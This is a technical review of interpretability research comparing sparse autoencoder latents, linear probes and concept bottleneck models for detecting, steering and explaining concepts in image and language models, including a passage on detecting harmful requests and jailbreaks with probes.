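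Another approach is to discard unreliable machine-made labels. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, keep a label only if the detector's confidence exceeds a threshold. They choose the threshold on a separate set of images in a way that guarantees limits on three average losses for new images of the same kind. These losses measure whether the kept concepts fit the image's class better than other classes, cover the concepts listed for that class and avoid repeating each other. All three depend on similarity scores from image and text encoders, not on human judgement, so the guarantee doesn't establish that a labelled concept is in the image.

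## Which works better for detecting or steering a concept that can be labelled?

Directions trained on labels have detected concepts better than SAE latents in nearly every comparison so far. The best supervised methods usually steer better too, but the gap is smaller, and an SAE latent can steer nearly as well as some of them if it is chosen using labels or its measured effect on the output.

Many of the supervised detectors in these comparisons are linear probes. Like a CBM's concept unit, a probe is trained to detect a labelled concept, but it reads from an existing network whose output doesn't have to pass through it. The comparisons therefore provide evidence about concept supervision but don't test the bottleneck.

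### Detection in 113 tasks

An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks. With plenty of good labels, a probe on the activation should therefore do at least as well as a probe on the latents. SAEs might have an advantage when good labels are scarce. If one latent already tracks the concept, a classifier that reads only a few latents should need fewer examples than a probe with thousands of weights, and it should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

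Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. They recorded the activation of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text. Their SAE probe fits a logistic regression to the latents, usually 16 or 128, whose average values differ most between the two classes. The baselines were logistic regression on the activation itself and four other standard classifiers.

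To measure what SAEs add, they simulated a practitioner who tries every baseline and keeps whichever does best on validation data. They then added SAE probes to the options. With balanced classes and up to 1,024 examples, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly.

The harder conditions didn't help the SAEs either:

| Condition | What the researchers changed | Effect of using SAE probes |
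|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Imbalanced classes | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No average gain |
| Noisy labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Shifted data | Test texts translated or otherwise altered, in 8 tasks | Often worse than logistic regression |

In one of the shifted tasks, the classifier had to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. A single latent did this with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. A reader couldn't tell this from the latent's description, "mentions of living rooms".

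In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for SAE probes when they pooled each latent by taking its highest value over the whole text. When Kantamneni and colleagues pooled latents this way, the share of tasks on which an SAE probe won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% after they added a baseline probe that learns which tokens to attend to.

They also compared eight types of SAE and found no statistically significant improvement in probing from the newer ones. Their post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* suggests that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on tasks like these.

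A set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical gave a more favourable result. One latent fired on ungrammatical text but often disagreed with the labels. When the researchers had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, about 25% of the labels turned out to be wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was right considerably more often than logistic regression. The SAE learned this latent without the labels, so their errors didn't affect it. Over all the sentences, however, the latent and logistic regression were about equally accurate, so the latent must have done worse where the labels were correct.

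### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test of detecting when a user asks for help with something harmful. Their data contained harmful and harmless requests to Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful requests included a jailbreak, text meant to trick the model into complying. Some harmless requests looked harmful, such as those asking the model to count the words in a dangerous request. A shifted test set used different sources, jailbreaks and ways of making harmless requests look harmful.

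A linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the shifted set. The best single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. About 20 latents together could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on the shifted set. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions to test whether the SAE had lost the relevant information. Their AUC was lower than that of probes on the original activations by about 0.002 on ordinary test data and 0.048 on the shifted set. The SAE's reconstruction error therefore hurt detection mainly on unfamiliar requests.

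The comparison may slightly understate what SAEs contributed. Smith and colleagues inspected SAE latents and noticed that only the harmless requests contained questions. They removed this and other giveaways before the final comparison, since the linear probe might otherwise have relied on them. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a collection of human and AI texts, where the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop. They could also find it without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe over a large body of text and looking at what it responded to.

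It isn't clear whether the SAE failed to learn harmful intent or whether Gemma represents it as a mixture of many simpler features. After these results and similar ones from other groups, the DeepMind team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

### Information spread over many latents

In a model of proteins, most of the information was present in the SAE but spread across its latents. In *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1*, Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied a network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape. Its trunk processes the protein's sequence, and a second module generates the positions of the atoms. The researchers looked for three local shapes, called helices, strands and coils.

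At the end of the trunk, linear probes beat the best single latent by 0.12 to 0.32 in F1. The probe scored 0.85 for helices and 0.82 for strands, while the best latent scored 0.73 and 0.51. But a probe trained on all 2,048 latents reached about 97% of the ordinary probe's score in the trunk, and about 82% in the second module. Similarly, on ImageNet, the latents together predicted a CBM's concept scores much better than any one latent matched a concept.

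Label quality made an even bigger difference. When Jedryszek and colleagues scored the helix probe against a database that annotates only some parts of each protein, its F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.41. About 90% of the apparent false alarms were unannotated helices. Missing labels can make both probes and SAE latents look worse than they are.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared methods on both detection and steering. For each of four layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, it used 500 concepts taken from automatically written descriptions of public SAE latents. Each concept had 144 training examples, of which half were responses that a language model wrote to include the concept and half were ordinary responses from Gemma. The detection test also included near misses, such as texts that use a related word in another sense.

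In the steering test, each method pushes Gemma towards a concept while it answers an unrelated instruction. Another language model then rates the answer as 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (c), follows the instruction (i) and reads fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero for any of the three makes the score zero. A model that just repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" therefore scores zero.

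*Difference in means* steers with the difference between the average activation when the concept is present and the average when it is absent. *ReFT-r1*, which the researchers introduced, learns a single direction that both detects the concept and makes Gemma more likely to write the example responses. The table shows averages over the four layers, using AUC to measure detection.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
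|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA (small changes to the weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Choosing SAE latents with labelled examples instead of their automatic descriptions raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of the SAEs' weakness came from poor descriptions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions are often shallow. The detection tasks were fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

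The linear probe was one of the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE latents. The earlier example, with black wings at (1, 0) and a forest background at (1, 1), suggests why. Adding the probe's weights, (1, −1), to an activation adds black wings twice and subtracts a forest background, whereas adding an SAE atom along (1, 0) adds only black wings.

Training on labels alone therefore doesn't produce a good steering direction. ReFT-r1 was trained on the same examples as the probe but scored more than five times as high, probably because it was also trained for its effect on Gemma's output.

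The protein model had another good detector that didn't steer. The strand probe had an F1 of 0.78 on held-out proteins, but adding its direction to the activations didn't increase the share of strands in the predicted structure. Adding the helix and coil probes' directions raised the shares of those shapes by about 4 and 6 percentage points. Jedryszek and colleagues suspect that the network stores the pairing of strands in a separate set of activations that their edits couldn't reach. Probes weren't always worse than latents at steering, since the coil probe worked and the best coil latent didn't.

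### Choosing latents by what they do

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that AxBench used the wrong latents. Some latents mainly detect a pattern in the text, while others mainly affect what the model writes. One latent tested in the paper fires on the word "primary". Amplifying it strongly made Gemma repeat "school", as if continuing a sentence that ended in "primary".

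They therefore give each latent an *output score*:

1. Compare the latent's atom with the model's output weights, and list the 20 tokens that it promotes most.
2. Amplify the latent while the model reads a neutral phrase, "In my experience,".
3. Find which of the 20 tokens now ranks highest among the model's predictions, and compute (1 − rank / vocabulary size) · probability.

A high output score means amplifying the latent makes the model likely to write one of the tokens it should promote. The method needs no concept labels. Latents with high output scores were mostly in later layers, and few of them also fired on the tokens they promote.

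Dropping the latents that scored below 0.1 improved steering on Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE in the new test, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE in the new test, high output scores only | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompt in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing their results with AxBench's figures. Their own SAEs already scored higher than AxBench's before filtering, perhaps because of different instructions or inconsistent ratings. Filtering raised those higher scores by a factor of 1.9 in one layer and 1.2 in the other.

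The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose latent failed the test, while the averages for ReFT-r1 and prompts include all concepts. The filter identifies latents that can steer, but it doesn't help someone whose concept has only a poor latent.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used human labels instead of automatic descriptions. Their concept labels were the tags, such as "baseball", that users had chosen for posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. After removing latents with very low output scores, they kept up to 50 of the best matches between latents and tags in each forum. On several forums, the selected latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but usually less well than prompts. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so the results seem to be due mostly to good labels.

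But Jørgensen and Hansen picked the tags that the SAE matched best, and a user may want a different one. Prompts also scored higher on these tags than on the automatic descriptions, so the tags may have been easier concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompts are a hard baseline to beat because the model was trained to follow instructions.

Using more than one latent may also improve steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents most strongly associated with a concept are not the best set for steering. Other latents that point in a similar direction to a linear probe steer about as well, perhaps because the concept has split across them. Adding these latents should help, but finding them requires labels to train the probe.

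In the GPT-2 name task, too, SAE edits came close to supervised ones only when the researchers used known attributes to set up the SAEs. Most of the larger steering tests used a single model family, Gemma 2, so the gaps may differ in other models.

### New combinations of familiar features

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that superposition can make both probes and SAEs fail when familiar features occur in a new combination.

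The three colour arrows show how this can happen. Suppose the training images contain red with green or green with blue, but never red with blue. The task is to say whether the amount of red is above 0.5. From an activation (x, y), a linear probe can compute

score = x + 0.58 · y

For the three arrows, this score equals the amount of red minus the amount of blue. When red appears with green, there is no blue, so the score is the amount of red. When green appears with blue, there is no red, so the score is never above zero. The probe therefore classifies every training image correctly. But for a new image with 0.8 red and 0.6 blue, the score is only 0.2, and the probe wrongly predicts that red is absent.

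An SAE latent with the same encoder weights would produce the same error, because a standard encoder also applies one fixed weighted sum to every input. *Per-input sparse inference* instead searches separately for each activation, looking for the smallest total amount of the three colours that rebuilds it. Here it finds 0.8 red and 0.6 blue, a total of 1.4. Adding 0.1 of every colour would give the same activation, because equal amounts cancel, but the total would be 1.7. The search finds the right answer even though red and blue never appeared together in training.

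The advantage can be large when there are many features. If 100 out of a million features are active at once, the theory suggests that this kind of search needs roughly 920 dimensions, while linear readouts need about 20,000. A typical language-model layer has a few thousand dimensions, which is between these two estimates, though both ignore constant factors.

This search depends on having the right dictionary. On artificial data with up to 10,000 features, a search with the true dictionary was about 97% accurate on new combinations. When the method also had to learn the dictionary, it beat a linear probe on data with up to 500 features, by 92% to 83%, but did worse than the probe when there were more features. The SAEs had no consistent advantage over the probe at any size.

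Replacing an SAE's encoder with the search didn't help much, because the SAE's atoms pointed in the wrong directions. Choi and colleagues got a similar result when they applied sparse coding to a TopK SAE with the wrong atoms.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried their method on Gemma 2 2B, where its codes averaged 95.8% accuracy over eight text-classification tasks, compared with 95.6% for the original activations and 94.6% for a TopK SAE. These tasks don't hold out any combinations of concepts, so they don't test the theory. The DeepMind probe's near-perfect score on new jailbreaks suggests that linear probes can generalise well in practice, at least for some concepts.

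### Known and unknown concepts

All of these tests start from a concept that someone has already named. *Position* argues that SAEs are more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. Someone who can name a concept can write a prompt or collect examples of it. But if they want to know why some headlines attract more readers, they may not know which concepts to label or put in a CBM, and an SAE gives them a long list of candidates.

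Movva and colleagues tested this use in 2025 on several datasets, including headlines with known reader engagement. They trained an SAE on vectors representing the texts, selected the latents that best predicted the outcome, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more engagement". Their method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than topic models, direct prompting of a language model and other alternatives did, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

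A latent's mistakes matter less when it is used to suggest hypotheses, because researchers can then label the headlines for that concept directly and check whether it predicts engagement. A latent that misses a third of the headlines about protests could still suggest the right hypothesis, although it would be a poor detector. This approach still uses supervision, because researchers use engagement data to choose which latents to keep, but those data label the outcome rather than the concepts.

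The protein study supports a similar view. Its probes were better wherever labels existed, but a companion study found latents for functional patterns missing from the annotation database. Smith and colleagues also still expect SAEs to help investigate unexplained model failures.

The weakness of this argument is that researchers can count what an SAE misses only for concepts they already know. If an SAE doesn't isolate harmful intent, which researchers knew to look for, it may also miss important concepts that nobody has thought of. An incomplete list of concepts can still produce hypotheses worth testing. But audits for bias or deception often need to show that a model doesn't use a concept, and failing to find a latent for it is only weak evidence of that.

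## Do discovered features make better bottlenecks than concepts chosen in advance?

Bottlenecks built from discovered features are usually more accurate than those built from concepts chosen in advance, especially when each decision can use only a few concepts. Discovery may not be the reason, though. The most thoroughly tested method uses an SAE only to find candidate concepts, then trains its concept units on labels from a stronger annotator than the competing methods used.

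The argument for discovered features is that a list written in advance may include concepts that no photograph shows or that the backbone can't detect. Language models have proposed "warm to the touch" and "medical report" as concepts for classifying photographs of skin lesions. An SAE computes its latents from the backbone's activations, so the backbone can detect whatever they respond to.

### Naming an SAE's latents

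The approach goes back to Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*. They build a CBM in three steps:

1. Train an SAE on CLIP's activations for about three million web images.
2. Compare each atom with CLIP's vectors for the 20,000 most common English words, and name the latent after the closest word.
3. Freeze the latents and fit a sparse linear classifier from them to the classes of a task.

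Nobody has to label any concepts, and the same latents can serve many tasks. With a vision transformer from CLIP, this CBM reached 79.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.4% for LF-CBM and 80.2% for a linear classifier on the activations themselves.

But this accuracy is weak evidence that the concepts are good. An SAE's decoder is linear, so a linear classifier with weights w on the rebuilt activation ĥ has an exact equivalent on the latents:

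w·ĥ = Σⱼ (w·dⱼ)·zⱼ + constant

An SAE that reconstructs well therefore supports an accurate classifier whatever its latents mean, as long as the classifier can use enough of them.

The names also depend on the vocabulary. Two latents for different kinds of bridge both got the name "bridge". When Rao and colleagues added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the word list, each latent got the correct name. When they removed "bridge", the names became "prague" and "lisbon". User study participants found the latents more consistent than CLIP's neurons. However, latents whose atoms were far from every word in the vocabulary often showed no recognisable concept.

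Using the names to fix a model is a better test of them. The researchers trained a classifier on photographs in which land birds always appeared on land and water birds always on water, then tested it on all four combinations. The names separated birds from backgrounds well enough that keeping only the concepts whose names referred to birds raised accuracy on water birds on land from 57.5% to 71.3%, and overall accuracy from 82.8% to 89.4%.

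### Replacing the latents with supervised units

De Santis, Tong and colleagues treat a latent's name as a hypothesis that may be wrong. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, they build a *Mechanistic CBM*, or M-CBM, which uses the latents to choose concepts and then throws them away:

1. **Extract.** They train an SAE on the activations of a network that has already learned the task. They drop latents that fire so rarely that removing them hardly affects the network's predictions.
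2. **Name.** GPT-4.1 sees ten images that activate a latent strongly, with the relevant region highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. It writes a short description, which may not be the name of a class. The researchers merge concepts whose descriptions are nearly identical.
3. **Label.** GPT-4.1 marks up to about 1,000 images per concept as showing it or not. In half of them the latent fires, usually strongly. In the rest it doesn't fire, and half of those are images that look similar to the active ones.
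4. **Train.** They discard the latents and train new concept units on the labels, with the backbone frozen. A sparse linear classifier then predicts the answer from the units' scores.

The last step is ordinary sequential CBM training. The final models had 278 concepts for birds, 73 for skin lesions and 2,648 for ImageNet. Labelling cost about $0.14 per concept, because the latents had already been used to select which images to label. Running VLG-CBM's object detector over all of ImageNet for every concept would have taken about 300 GPU-days.

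Retraining on labels can change what a unit detects. Suppose a latent fires only on shrikes, and GPT-4.1 describes it as "black mask across eyes". If the latent became the concept unit, it would still detect only shrikes under that name. In an M-CBM, other birds with black masks should also get the label, so the new unit has to learn to detect the mask. This correction works only if GPT-4.1 labels those other birds correctly.

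### Counting the concepts behind a decision

Comparing CBMs at the same NEC, the average number of nonzero weights per class, limits leakage but also limits the vocabulary. With three classes and an NEC of 5, a model can use at most 15 concepts in total, even if the images within a class vary widely.

De Santis and colleagues instead count the concepts that matter for each image. The contribution of concept k to class r is

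u = | score of k · weight of k for r |

The *number of contributing concepts* (NCC) is the smallest number of concepts whose contributions add up to at least 95% of the total, averaged over all images and classes. If five concepts contribute 5, 3, 1.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the total is 10 and the largest three reach 9.5, so the count is three. NEC would count all five. The scores are standardised, so a concept can also contribute by being clearly absent.

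The table shows accuracy at an NCC of 5. "Black box" is the original network without a bottleneck. For Discover-then-Name, the table shows the better result from two CLIP backbones.

| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, class-agnostic labels | 69.1% | 64.6% | too costly to run |
| LF-CBM | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
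| Discover-then-Name | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |

M-CBM outperforms the other models in every comparison, but by much less when the models may use more concepts. Its lead over LF-CBM falls from 15.6 to 3.1 percentage points on birds and from 10.0 to 4.6 on ImageNet when results are averaged over NCC limits from 5 to 30. On birds, M-CBM barely improves with more concepts, so its advantage there is mostly that it needs fewer concepts per decision. M-CBM also reaches 72.5% on birds and 71.2% on ImageNet at an NEC of 5, so the new measure, NCC, doesn't explain its high scores.

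M-CBM's units also predict their concepts better than VLG-CBM's do. Their average AUC was 0.90 on birds and 0.81 on skin lesions, compared with 0.62 and 0.73 for VLG-CBM. On ImageNet, M-CBM averaged 0.89. For the worst tenth of the bird concepts, M-CBM averaged 0.79 and VLG-CBM averaged 0.46, which is worse than guessing.

These scores show that M-CBM's labels are easier to learn, but not that they are correct, because each model predicts its own annotator's labels. The researchers compared GPT-4.1's labels with human labels for the bird attributes, and 69% matched. Showing GPT-4.1 one image at a time instead of a grid of 25 raised this to 74%, but would have required 25 times as many calls. The human labels are noisy too, so neither figure measures GPT-4.1's true accuracy. M-CBM probably also had easier test images, since its procedure favours those where a latent fires strongly or not at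 all.

### Labels that give away the class

The table uses a modified version of VLG-CBM because the original normally searches each photograph only for concepts listed for its class, so the concept labels reveal the class. If "black wings" is listed for crows but not for blackbirds, the detector never checks blackbirds for black wings, and they are all labeled "absent". A unit named "black wings" can then match these labels only by learning to tell crows from blackbirds.

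De Santis and colleagues tested this *class-conditioned annotation* by replacing every concept with a meaningless phrase such as "bird pizza". VLG-CBM was still nearly as accurate as the black box on birds, with only one or two concepts per decision. Srivastava and colleagues used the same kind of labels in their own tests, so VLG-CBM's high accuracy on birds there is poor evidence that its concepts are meaningful.

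With class-agnostic labels, the detector searches every image for every concept. Accuracy fell with these labels for both real and random phrases, and the real ones did only slightly better at a low NCC. With random phrases, M-CBM and class-agnostic VLG-CBM did about equally well. With real concepts, M-CBM clearly beat both random-phrase models at an NCC of 3 to 5, but from about 10 upwards it did no better than with random phrases. So on birds, we can learn much about the concepts only from results at a low NCC.

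Some of that advantage may come from reference images rather than the concepts. For real concepts, GPT-4.1 also saw 25 reference images that activated the latent most strongly. The researchers left these out for random phrases because the images would have revealed the original concept. If a latent fires mostly on one species, its reference images show that species, and GPT-4.1 might label birds partly by how much they resemble it.

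One experiment is evidence against this. The researchers replaced 5 of the 25 reference images with images of a different concept. GPT-4.1 then wrongly accepted 23% of images that showed only the other concept, compared with 20% of ordinary negatives, a difference that was not statistically significant. But a few odd images are easier to ignore than something all 25 have in common.

### How much of the gain comes from discovery?

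M-CBM differs from its rivals in more than the source of its concepts, and the annotator matters most among these other differences. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 with InternVL3.5, an open-weight model, accuracy at an NCC of 5 fell only to 71.4% on birds, still above VLG-CBM. On ImageNet it fell from 72.2% to 56.8%, below both LF-CBM and Discover-then-Name. InternVL3.5 wrote vaguer and more repetitive descriptions, so more of them were merged, leaving 1,768 concepts instead of 2,648. Discovering concepts evidently doesn't guarantee a good bottleneck if their names and labels are poor.

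A difference in backbones complicates only the comparison with Discover-then-Name, which needs CLIP. The other models used the same backbones as M-CBM, but these had already been trained on the task, which makes an SAE more likely to find features that help with it. On birds, M-CBM's SAE preserved about 98% of the network's accuracy with eight latents active per image. An SAE trained on general web images lacks this advantage, which may be one reason Discover-then-Name does so badly on birds when it can use only a few concepts.

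M-CBM also combines reconstruction with supervision rather than comparing them. Reconstruction supplies the candidate concepts, but GPT-4.1's labels determine what each unit learns, and the class labels determine which units the classifier uses. A cleaner test would have GPT-4.1 label the same number of images using a list of concepts written in advance, then compare the two bottlenecks. The published comparison includes neither this test nor a CBM trained on human concept labels.

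### Changing only the list of concepts

*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) comes closer to such a test. Its method, PCBM-ReD, also starts with an SAE on CLIP. One model describes the images that most activate each latent, and another turns the descriptions into candidate concepts. It rejects those that aren't visible, don't help distinguish the classes or describe only the background. A greedy search then repeatedly adds the concept whose CLIP text vector most reduces the error in reconstructing the image vectors.

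Like M-CBM, PCBM-ReD discards the latents, but it uses the text vectors as its dictionary instead of training new units on concept labels. For each image, it finds the sparse combination of these vectors that best rebuilds the image's vector. The weights in this combination are the concept scores, and a linear classifier predicts the class from the rebuilt vector.

Gong and colleagues replaced the discovered candidate concepts with either concepts written by a language model or common concepts from WordNet, a large dictionary of word meanings, and kept the rest of the method the same. The discovered concepts gave higher average accuracy across three datasets. Accuracy also dropped when the concepts came from an image encoder other than the one used for classification. Both results support the idea that discovered concepts better suit the encoder they came from.

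However, they mainly measure how well a set of phrases can rebuild CLIP's vectors. Over 11 datasets, PCBM-ReD averaged 87.0% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for a linear classifier on the original vectors. Without any training on the class labels, it matched CLIP's average of 69.7%. A classifier using such a close copy of the vectors would do well even if some phrases made little sense. The top concepts for one bassoon included "a long-handled tool", and those for a Tibetan terrier included "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes". Still, 39 volunteers rated PCBM-ReD's explanations higher than those based on a language model's list, including on whether the concepts described the image.

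A limit on concepts can also make a large difference to accuracy. In tests by Gong and colleagues, Discover-then-Name got 68.4% on birds with a CLIP ResNet-50 backbone and no such limit. In tests by De Santis and colleagues, it got 38.2% with the same kind of backbone and an NCC of 5. Most of this gap probably comes from the limit, although the two groups trained their own versions.

### Bottlenecks without a vocabulary

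A bottleneck can use discovered concepts without naming them. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, represent each concept by the image crops that match it best. They find the concepts with non-negative matrix factorisation, which, like an SAE, rebuilds activations by adding up directions from a learned dictionary. Their unsupervised CBM (UCBM) scores each concept by its cosine similarity to the activation, keeps the k highest scores after subtracting a learned offset, and passes those to a sparse linear classifier.

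Keeping only the top k greatly reduces the number of concepts that can affect a decision. On ImageNet, UCBM used 42 concepts per image, while VLG-CBM used about 3,000 and LF-CBM about 4,200. VLG-CBM's count is high despite an NEC of 5 because it includes every concept that affects the score of any of the 1,000 classes. UCBM was also slightly more accurate, with 79.3% against 78.8% for VLG-CBM and 78.1% for LF-CBM. The black box got 80.9%.

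On birds, VLG-CBM led by 75.4% to 75.0%, but it used class-conditioned labels, so this small lead means little. When Schrodi and colleagues replaced the discovered directions with random ones, accuracy fell much faster as k shrank, so the choice of directions matters when k is small.

In a user study, people strongly preferred UCBM's explanations to LF-CBM's. Much of this preference could be because UCBM's explanations were shorter or used concepts that are actually in the image. When GPT-4o named the concepts, many of the names were poor, especially for abstract patterns, and people had to correct them.

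All of these methods fix the concepts before they train the final classifier. Learning the concepts and classifier together without concept labels can lose information. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports that in most such models, the concepts lose information about the image during training while they gain information about the answer. This happened even in models also trained to reconstruct the image.

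### Choosing latents by the errors that remain

An SAE trained on general images has thousands of latents, most of which are irrelevant to any one task. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, choose among them using a *teacher*, a small black-box classifier trained on the same frozen backbone. Their method, AnyBottle, adds one latent at a time:

1. Fit the teacher's outputs as closely as possible with a linear combination of the latents chosen so far. The part that they can't explain is the residual R.
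2. Take the images with the largest residuals, and find regions that the teacher relies on but the current bottleneck doesn't.
3. Make a shortlist of latents that fire in those regions.
4. Add the latent on the shortlist with the highest score, and repeat.

If cⱼ lists latent j's activations over all images, its score is

sⱼ = ‖cⱼᵀ·R‖ / ‖cⱼ‖

Dividing by ‖cⱼ‖ stops a latent's scale from affecting its score. In the earlier example, a nuisance feature had length 3 and the label feature had length 1. Four inputs cover the possible combinations: both features, label only, nuisance only, and neither. If the teacher outputs 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", subtracting the average leaves R = (½, ½, −½, −½). The nuisance latent's activations are (3, 0, 3, 0), which give a score of 0. The label latent's are (1, 1, 0, 0), which give 1/√2, or about 0.71. AnyBottle therefore picks the label latent, although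 reconstruction alone would favour the nuisance latent.

However, it can choose only from latents that the SAE has learned. If the SAE had room for just one feature and kept the nuisance, there would be no label latent to pick. Stammer and colleagues therefore first fine-tune the SAE to preserve the teacher's output as well as the activations, much as in end-to-end training. This helped most on skin lesions, which look very different from the SAE's original training images, and cut the bottleneck's shortfall against the teacher there from 12.4 percentage points to 2.2. Fine-tuning had no clear benefit for dog breeds or for a mixture of animals and machines.

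On six image datasets, AnyBottle kept between 34 and 447 of 8,192 candidate concepts, and its accuracy was at most 2.2 points below its teacher's. On a news-classification task, a classifier using 94 latents from a language model's SAE was as accurate as a linear classifier using more than 31,000.

The selection procedure improves accuracy less than these results suggest. Replacing it with random picks from the pool increased the average shortfall from 0.4 to 2.1 points, but almost all of the increase came from the skin lesion dataset. On the other five datasets, random picks were on average about as accurate as AnyBottle's choices. However, they required more concepts, about 190 per dataset instead of 85, and the image regions that activated each concept had less in common. So when the pool already suits the task, choosing latents based on the remaining errors mainly makes the concept list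 shorter and more coherent.

AnyBottle also copies the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher relies on a misleading background, a latent for that background reduces the residual and gets a high score. Unlike M-CBM, AnyBottle keeps the SAE's latents as its concept units, so it has no labels that could correct a misnamed latent. An automated agent called one latent "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", although several images that activated it seem to show chainsaw handles. Someone could catch that error by looking through the 34 concepts chosen for that dataset, but checking all 8,192 latents would be impractical.

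## Can one model be trained for both reconstruction and named concepts?

One model can learn both reconstruction and named concepts, and several recent systems do. Most reserve some units for user-named concepts, train those units on labels, and use unlabelled latents to reconstruct the rest of the activation. So far, combining the two seems to reduce reconstruction quality or task performance only modestly. It is harder to show that a named unit represents its concept and that the model uses it that way.

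### An audit of 65,536 latents

Kulkarni and colleagues first checked how many latents in an ordinary SAE are useful. They trained a Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 latents on CLIP's image encoder activations for ImageNet photographs and gave each latent two scores.

The interpretability score comes from CLIP-Dissect, an automatic labelling tool. For each image in a test set, the tool records how strongly the latent fires and CLIP's score for how well each phrase on a list of concepts fits the image. It labels the latent with the phrase whose CLIP scores across the images best match the latent's activations, and the strength of that match is the interpretability score.

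The steerability score uses LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images and processes them with the same CLIP encoder. The researchers give it a blank white image, set one latent to a high value and ask for a one-word description. A latent labelled "bread" scores well if LLaVA answers "bread" or something close in meaning.

| | Below-average steerability | Above-average steerability |
|---|---|---|
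| Below-average interpretability | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| Above-average interpretability | 19.9% | 18.8% |

Only 18.8% of latents scored above average on both, but some latents will fall below the average however good the SAE is. When the researchers used the average steerability of CLIP's own neurons as the threshold instead, the share rose to 29.1%.

Latents that were easier to interpret were only slightly more likely to be useful for steering the model. About 49% of the latents with above-average interpretability also had above-average steerability, compared with 41% of the others.

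Kulkarni and colleagues also measured what share of the concepts on several lists were the best label for at least one latent. The share was 96% for the 1,197 concepts in Broden, but only 73% and 55% for two longer lists of concepts related to ImageNet, even though the SAE was trained on ImageNet and had many more latents than there were concepts.

This count may exaggerate the gap. Each latent gets only one label, so a latent for sofas might get the label "couch" and leave "sofa" uncovered. On the other hand, a concept counts as covered even if its latent matches it poorly.

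### Replacing weak latents with concept units

The *Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoder* (CB-SAE) removes the low-scoring latents and adds units for missing concepts:

1. **Prune.** Add each latent's two scores, keep the best 30,000 latents and delete the rest.
2. **Choose concepts.** Take the user's list and drop every concept that a remaining latent already covers. In the main experiment, this left about 2,200 concepts.
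3. **Add concept units.** Give each of these concepts its own encoder weights and its own atom.
4. **Train.** Freeze the remaining latents and train only the new units.

The rebuilt activation is

ĥ = D·z + D_c·top5(c) + b

where z holds the remaining latents, c holds the concept units' scores and D_c holds their atoms. Only the five highest-scoring concept units contribute to each reconstruction.

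Three losses train the new units:

- **Reconstruction.** The rebuilt activation should be close to the original in squared error. This loss trains both the encoder weights and the atoms.
- **Interpretability.** CLIP scores how well each concept's name fits each image, and the concept units should produce the same pattern of scores. This loss trains only the encoder weights.
- **Steerability.** The rebuilt activation passes through the concept encoder a second time, and the new scores should again match CLIP's. This loss trains only the atoms.

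The third loss trains the atom for "mansion" to add something that the concept encoder detects as a mansion. A linear probe is not trained to do this, which may be one reason good probes often steer badly. Adding the third loss improved steerability by 2.9% and had little effect on interpretability.

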